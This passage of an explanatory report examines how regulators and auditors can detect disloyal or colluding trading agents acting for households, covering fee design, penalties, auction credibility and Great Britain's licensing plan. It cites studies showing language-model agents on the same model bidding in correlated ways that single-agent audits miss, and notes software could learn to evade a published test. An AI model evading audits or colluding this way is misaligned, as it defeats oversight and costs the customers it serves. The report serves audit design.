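Firms can also learn to evade a screen. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked rigged and wrote to a random subset, explaining the screen and its result. Afterwards the screen no longer detected collusion among the firms that received a letter, but it still worked on the others. However, prices did not change significantly, and firms that narrowly won still tended to have less recent work than those that narrowly lost, which suggests that they were still taking turns. The 2024 version of the paper reports the first result more cautiously, finding only that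 the screen became less able to detect collusion. Both versions conclude that the firms were probably hiding the evidence.

Software could adapt to a published test even faster, especially if its developer used the test to train it. Kawai and Nakabayashi suggest that regulators avoid giving firms detailed evidence that they could easily conceal. Operators still need to know what standard they have to meet, so an auditor could publish it, such as low regret measured by the household's instructions, and keep secret some of its screens for suspicious patterns.

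### What market monitors can see

Market monitors are well placed to run such screens because they see every participant's bids. Their record is mixed: they alerted FERC to American Efficient, but FERC's order came about 12 years after the conduct began. Monitors also exist to protect the market, not an operator's customers. An operator that sells at a fair price and keeps part of the money does nothing unusual in the market.

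A monitor who compares different buyers' bids can detect patterns that no audit of a single agent would reveal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers buyers whose bids rise and fall together because their agents run on the same model. Suppose two buyers each bid a random amount between zero and $1, and the higher bid wins and sets the price. The seller receives 67 cents on average if they bid independently, but only 50 cents if their bids are always identical. Each buyer's bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so an auditor who looks at one buyer at a time cannot notice the difference.

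Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits would probably miss this too. Honest bidders have some regret because their bids vary for reasons an auditor cannot explain. In the simulations, sharing that variation did not increase regret, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass linked ones.

To test whether real agents behave this way, Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid explained by the details of the order, then measured how closely the remainders moved together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with almost zero for pairs on different models. The correlation weakened when the agents chose their bids more randomly. This is decent evidence that the effect exists, but the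 effect was small.

Comparing bidders in pairs exposes connections between them but also raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Many bidders with no known connection had highly correlated bids. To limit false alarms to 5%, an auditor would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how strictly the researchers removed related bidders. More data did not lower the threshold, because the correlations were real and not due to chance.

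Regulators could count independent decision-makers rather than bidding identities. In one day's data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and a standard index of market concentration was about three and a half times as high when calculated by operator as when calculated by identity. An electricity regulator could do the same by requiring aggregators to declare whose bidding software they use. If ten aggregators all rely on one vendor, households may get less competition than they would from ten independent bidders.

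### Proof that a bid followed a rule

Operators may be unwilling to show anyone their bidding rules, but cryptography can let an auditor check that bids follow a rule without seeing it. Before trading begins, the operator publishes a short code calculated from the rule. The code doesn't reveal the rule, but the operator cannot change the rule later without producing a different code. For each bid, the operator then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the bid follows from the rule behind the published code and the recorded inputs, without disclosing the rule.

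Such proofs could close a loophole in the regret audit, which assumes that the seller draws its prices at random, as it claims. A dishonest operator could make a 40-cent ask look like a bad choice by asking 40 cents only on evenings when it expected the market price to be low, then recording those asks as random trials. Hartline, Long and Zhang say that modern cryptography lets a seller easily prove that its draws were random, but they do not build or test a system for doing this.

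A proof that the agent followed its rule does not show that the rule is loyal. Robinhood's order-routing program would have passed this check, because the bias was in which firms were eligible. The proof also depends on accurate inputs, since an operator that enters a false battery level can still prove that it calculated the bid according to the rule. The meter would have to sign its readings so that the operator could not alter them.

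### Who pays the auditor, and what pooled records add

An auditor that an operator chooses and pays has a reason not to upset the operator, which can hire someone more agreeable next year. Customers never see the working papers. Even an independent auditor does little to inform customers if its report is confidential, as the consultant's report on Robinhood was. It would be safer for a regulator or market operator to appoint the auditor, pay it from a levy on all aggregators, and publish the main results.

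The levy can be small if operators have many customers. If a full audit costs $140,000 a year, an aggregator with 7,000 households would need $20 from each, much less than the $144 a year that a household would lose to an operator keeping $12 a month. With only 100 households, the levy would be $1,400 each, so small operators would need a cheaper audit, perhaps one that used standard software and checked only a sample of evenings.

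An auditor with many customers' records can make some checks that a single customer cannot. When an aggregator receives one payment for its whole pool, a household cannot check its own share, but an auditor can add up all the households' credits and compare the total with that payment. If the market paid $504,000 for the energy of 7,000 households and their credits total $420,000, the aggregator kept $84,000, an average of $12 per household.

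Pooled records can also show whether an operator favors some customers. Suppose the operator with 200 batteries, of which only 100 can sell at the best hour, has half of them on newer contracts that pay it more. If it chose at random each evening, a household on an older contract would expect to sell on 15 of 30 such evenings. A household that sold on only 12 would have no reason to complain, because chance alone would produce a result that low nearly one time in five. But if all 100 households on older contracts averaged 12, their total would be 1,200 sales, when random choice would give about 1,500 and rarely miss that by more than 40. The auditor would still have to check that those households' batteries held as much charge as the others.

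More households do not always provide more evidence. If 7,000 batteries all sell at six o'clock on the same evening, the auditor has only one test of whether six was a good choice. Pooling households' data quickly shows how an operator divides money and opportunities among them, but judging its bids still takes many evenings. Households with different instructions also need separate calculations, because a bid that suits a household seeking income may be wrong for one that wants backup power.

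Detailed meter readings can reveal when people are at home, so customers may not want to share them widely. The auditor could collect the readings under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals for each operator. It could also send each household its own result, including how much the household earned compared with the reference agent and how much the operator kept.

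## How pay and market rules can remove the reasons to cheat

An auditor has less to look for if an operator earns nothing by cheating. The profit from cheating depends on the operator's fee, the chance of detection, the penalty, and the rules of the market where the agent trades.

### What each fee rewards

Suppose an operator could charge a household a flat $12 a month, 20% of its battery's revenue, or 20% of what the battery saves compared with a benchmark, such as the household's earlier bills. The table shows what the operator would gain from four changes.

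| Fee | $1 more in sales, at no cost to the household | $1 more in sales that costs the household $1.25 | Benchmark rises by $1 | Operator secretly keeps $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 20% of revenue | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0 | $0.80 |
| 20% of savings | $0.20 | −$0.05 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

A flat fee rewards an operator for signing up customers and spending little on them. Suppose a better price forecast costs $1.50 a month per household and raises revenue by $12. An operator with a 20% share would earn an extra $2.40, so it would buy the forecast. An operator paid a flat fee would buy it only if customers might otherwise leave, and few would notice the difference.

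Paying the operator a share of revenue gives it a reason to make every possible sale, including sales that lose the household money. Selling 8 kWh at 12 cents per kWh brings in 96 cents. If recharging costs 10 cents per kWh and battery wear another 5, the household spends $1.20 to earn that 96 cents, and it also owes the operator 19 cents.

A share of savings corrects this, but the operator can earn more by inflating the benchmark. If the household's bill would have been $140 and is now $80, an operator that takes 20% of the $60 saving earns $12. If it persuades the household to use an unusually cold month as the comparison, the benchmark might rise to $170 and the fee to $18 for the same service. The reference agent from an audit would be a better benchmark because the operator doesn't control it. But if the reference agent would have earned $65 and the operator's agent earned $72, the bonus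 would be 20% of $7, or $1.40, so the operator would still need a flat fee to cover its costs.

An operator can add a hidden margin to any of these fees. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. If the seller asks $100, the middleman can tell the buyer $115 and keep the extra $15 if the buyer accepts. Neither side can detect this unless they compare the prices they were given, so a simple remedy is to send both the same receipt.

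A revenue share reduces the temptation to take outside payments but rarely removes it. In the earlier example, a side payment of $2.40 a month led the operator to choose a buyer who paid the household $4.80 less. With a 20% share, the operator loses 96 cents of its fee and is still $1.44 ahead. The side payment would stop being worthwhile only if the operator's share exceeded 50%. The household would then keep at most $36 of its $72, compared with about $54 if a dishonest operator took 20%.

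### When cheating stops paying

No affordable fee completely removes the temptation to cheat, so penalties must offset what remains. An operator with a 20% revenue share that secretly keeps a dollar loses 20 cents of its fee, so it gains 80 cents. If the chance of detection is 5%, deterring the operator takes a penalty of at least $0.80 / 0.05 = $16 per diverted dollar, including the dollar it gives back. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty to $1.60. In general, a penalty of *F* per diverted dollar deters an operator with revenue share *s* if *p* × *F* is at least 1 − *s*, where *p* is the chance of detection.

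This calculation assumes that the operator cares only about expected profit, knows the odds, and pays promptly and in full. An operator that took $12 a month from 7,000 households for two years would divert about $2 million and, at $16 per dollar diverted, owe about $32 million. If it had only $5 million in assets, any fine above that would not deter it further. American Efficient's bankruptcy shows that this is a practical problem. Fines on individual managers help, because a manager cannot escape them by closing the company.

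Voltus returned $7.08 million and paid a $10.92 million penalty, $18 million in all, in the settlement over capacity its customers had not agreed to provide. If the $7.08 million was its whole gain, those terms would deter a profit-maximizing company only if the chance of detection was above about 39% (7.08/18). Delay raises that threshold, to about 58% if the company pays five years after the gain and discounts future money by 8% a year. Legal fees and lost customers would lower it.

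The same calculation gives a threshold of about 3% for Enerwise, the company behind the stadium lights, and about 77% for the owners of the New York power plant that sold more capacity than it could provide. A company facing the owners' terms would have reason to exaggerate its capacity unless it expected to be caught more than three times in four.

Heavy penalties also put honest operators at risk. If an auditor has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an operator diverted $1 million, a penalty of $16 per diverted dollar exposes the operator to an expected loss of $160,000. The operator would have to charge its customers more or leave the market. Where a regulator can afford more accurate audits, they are therefore a better deterrent than bigger fines.

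### Markets where the best bid is the true value

Some auction rules give a disloyal agent fewer excuses for bidding anything other than what the customer thinks the item is worth. Suppose a small shop values an advertising slot at $5, and its agent bids that amount in a second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is $4, the shop wins, pays $4 and gains $1. A $6 bid has the same result, and a $3.50 bid loses the slot. If the highest rival bid is $5.50, a $5 bid loses, while a $6 bid wins the slot for 50 cents more than it is worth to the shop. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof because no other bid does better than $5, whatever the rivals do.

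An auditor can check this agent using only the shop's instructions and the bid. A bid of $4 is either a mistake or a favor to someone else. But in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, $4 might be a sensible attempt to get the slot cheaply, so the auditor would have to estimate how rivals were likely to bid before calling the agent disloyal.

In many markets, bidding what a good is truly worth to you is not the best strategy. Power TAC's wholesale auction sets the price halfway between the last accepted bid and the last accepted offer. If a buyer values a unit of electricity at $50 and a seller asks $30, a true bid produces a price of $40. Bidding $40 would lower the price to $35, but would lose the trade if the seller had asked $45. In *Multi-Unit Double Auctions*, Chandlekar, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained a program to bid under this rule because the best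 strategy becomes intractable to calculate with many traders. An auditor would have the same difficulty judging whether a low bid was loyal to the customer.

Repeated trading can create reasons to misreport even under a strategy-proof rule. The charge in a household's battery at six o'clock is worth at least what it could earn at eight, so its true value depends on a forecast, which an operator can slant. A platform that sees a shop bid $5 every day might also raise its minimum price to $4.90, and the shop would then have done better to bid less from the start.

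### Auctioneers who can cheat undetected

A second-price auction also relies on the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid honestly. In an example from Akbarpour and Li, a bidder offers $100, wins, and has to pay $99. Someone else may have bid $99, or the next bid may have been $60 and the auctioneer invented the higher one. Akbarpour and Li also quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

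Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit from breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. A first-price auction with sealed bids is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing others. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent rival bids to raise the price, but each one risks losing the sale because she does not know when the real bidder will drop out.

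| Auction | Needs only one sealed bid | Best bid is the true value | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

They prove that no auction can have all three properties if it maximizes the seller's expected revenue and only the winner pays. The proof assumes that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even an optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller's costs are private, because the auctioneer can then manipulate the minimum price.

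Publishing the final price does not solve the problem, because each losing bidder can assume that someone else made the second-highest bid. Publishing every bid with the bidder's digital signature would make it much harder to invent bids, but would reduce bidders' privacy. Cryptographers have also designed auctions that achieve all three aims with two rounds of messages, as long as the auctioneer cannot break the encryption. Electricity markets have a simpler safeguard, an independent grid operator that earns the same whatever the price and so has no reason to inflate it.

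### Misinforming one's own agent

Even with an honest auctioneer, customers may gain by lying to their own agents. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two users who each told a learning program what an item was worth to them. The programs then competed in millions of second-price auctions, increasingly favoring bids that would have been profitable in earlier auctions. In one simulation, the item was worth $1 to one user and 50 cents to the other.

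The first user's program soon won every time. The other program would have lost with any bid up to 50 cents, so bidding its true value worked no better than bidding less, and its bids spread out between zero and 50 cents. The winner therefore paid about 27 cents on average, instead of the 50 cents the rule should have produced.

A user who values the item at 40 cents can take advantage of this by lying to her program. If she tells it the truth, she always loses to the rival who values the item at 50 cents, but if she claims that it is worth $1 to her, she always wins, pays about 27 cents and gains 13 cents a round.

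In first-price auctions, by contrast, users did best by telling their programs the truth, because the winner ended up paying roughly what the item was worth to the rival. Kolumbus and Nisan proved these results for two bidders and particular types of learning program, and they expect sellers to lose less revenue when many advertisers compete. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), they show that users can have reasons to mislead their agents in other games too.

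This makes it harder to audit an agent by comparing its bids with the customer's recorded wishes, because the customer may have misreported them. The user who honestly reported 50 cents might also suspect her agent of disloyalty when it keeps losing. A household that sells a few kWh at a published price has little reason to lie, since its offers are too small to affect the price or what rival programs learn.

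### How language-model agents respond

A strategy-proof rule works as intended only if agents recognize that honesty is their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether LLM agents do, in markets without prices, such as school admissions. Five agents each ranked five schools on behalf of a student, and each school had one place. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find.

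One of the rules was deferred acceptance, in which each student first applies to her favorite school. Each school provisionally holds the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. A school can later replace that applicant with one it prefers, so a student loses nothing by trying her favorite school first. With two sets of preferences that other researchers had tested on people, the agents ranked schools honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people.

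Under the "Boston" rule, schools' acceptances are final in every round, so a student whose first choice rejects her may find her second choice already full. The agents often misreported their preferences under this rule, and when they did, they often got a better school. This suggests that they were responding to incentives and were not simply honest by habit.

The results were weaker for top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof rule that lets students trade their priority at different schools. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly honest between 70% and 90% of the time. An agent may misunderstand a complicated rule, so an auditor should hesitate to treat a false report under one as disloyalty. Hoshino and colleagues also found that agents sometimes named the rule in their reasoning, although the prompt did not name it. The agents may have been recalling textbooks, so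 a newly invented rule might work less well. Both models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, are behind today's best.

Language models can respond badly to information that might seem to make a market fairer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Matched pairs traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the buyer had offered at least what the seller asked. Bidding truthfully is not the best strategy under this rule. In one version, agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the other, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade the agents achieved in each version.

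| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Most agents became greedier when they had exact information. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs the seller $40. A seller who knows the buyer's value might ask $75, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost might offer $45. They fail to trade and together lose a possible $40 gain.

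Disclosure sometimes helped. When two agents bartered ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models reached better deals with exact values disclosed, because there were so many possible exchanges to search through. Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that knew both sides' values and proposed deals to maximize their total gain. The mediator came close to the best possible result, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better when they had less information. These results suggest giving a customer's private limits to an auditor or a neutral mediator, and publishing bids only after trading ends.

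### Limits on authority and contract terms

Customers can also set a spending cap, which limits how much they can lose to a disloyal agent on one purchase but doesn't ensure a good price. The shopper whose agent overpaid by $25 had set a cap. A cap also rules out any good deal priced just above it.

Requiring approval for unusual trades protects the customer better but delays them. When Australia's wholesale price is at its cap, a household that takes ten minutes to approve a trade could miss about A$17 in battery income. The household could instead approve such trades in advance, for example by letting the agent drain the battery below half only when the price exceeds A$5 per kWh. People who receive too many requests may also approve them without reading.

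A ban on exit fees would make it easier to leave a bad operator and would end tactics like AgentUDE's. But exit fees let operators offer cheap batteries. Suppose an operator takes $600 off the price of a battery and expects to recover this evenly over five years. A customer who leaves after one year costs the operator $480. If one customer in five did so, the loss would average $96 per customer, and the operator would have to recover it from customers or offer smaller discounts.

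Regulators can instead limit the exit fee to the operator's actual loss, but even that fee may keep customers from leaving. If an operator secretly takes $12 a month from a household, leaving saves the household $144 a year, so it would need more than three years to recover a $480 fee. Contracts could waive the fee when an audit finds self-dealing.

A stronger remedy is to forbid a company that runs an exchange from bidding there for customers, or an electricity retailer from trading its customers' batteries. This removes the conflicts of interest described earlier, but it would be drastic in Australia, where most operators of virtual power plants are retailers. Customers would lose those operators and any savings the retailers make by using batteries to avoid buying expensive power. A milder rule could require a retailer to pay its battery customers the published wholesale price whenever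 it uses their energy itself.

A cheaper safeguard is to require proof of consent. A grid operator could refuse to pay for a customer's capacity until the customer confirmed the enrollment and the size of the promised cut in electricity use. This would slow enrollment, and some willing customers would never reply.

### Great Britain's load-control licence

Great Britain plans to license companies that remotely control household devices such as batteries, heat pumps and car chargers. The plan, set out in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), covers the companies that send the control signals and those that sign up customers. The government intended to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026. If Parliament agrees, companies can apply from March 2027 and will need a licence from March 2028.

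Companies will have to check that their senior staff are "fit and proper" and give information to Ofgem, the energy regulator, when it reasonably asks. Those that deal with customers must treat them fairly and recommend only suitable services. They must also let customers leave on reasonable terms, and cannot charge an exit fee higher than the company's direct economic loss. These consumer protections cover households and small businesses.

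The licence is stricter about how customers join and leave than about how well an operator trades for them. Companies must explain their charges and the "nature" of any rewards, but need not say how much a customer will earn. The government chose this because market income is uncertain and a promised figure could mislead people. Unlike the rules for American stockbrokers, the consumer conditions do not include an explicit duty to seek the best price, so an operator could meet the explicit conditions and still bid carelessly.

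The government also plans to exempt companies that control devices for the customer's benefit and do not provide services to grid operators or wholesale traders. A company that does nothing but schedule car charging for when power is cheap might not need a licence, while an aggregator that sells battery power to the grid would. Licensing would therefore cover the companies with the most opportunity for self-dealing. The screening may be less strict, because a company will automatically receive a licence if Ofgem does not decide on its application during the transition period.

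A licence gives an operator something to lose, and Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) lists grounds for revoking one. In the earlier example, each household was worth $250 in future honest profit, so an operator with 7,000 households would lose $1.75 million if it had to close. But with a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is only $87,500, about what it could divert in a month at $12 per household.

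Licensing costs money too, and the cost per customer is higher for small companies. In the government's consultation, seven respondents expected the rule on letting customers leave to cost little or nothing, while two expected to need one more full-time employee. An employee costing £50,000 a year would add 50 pence per customer at a company with 100,000 customers and £50 at one with 1,000. Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy research organisation, urged the government to keep the rules proportionate to the risk and to support competition. The government is considering lighter treatment for small companies, which could keep more of them in the market but would leave their customers less protected.
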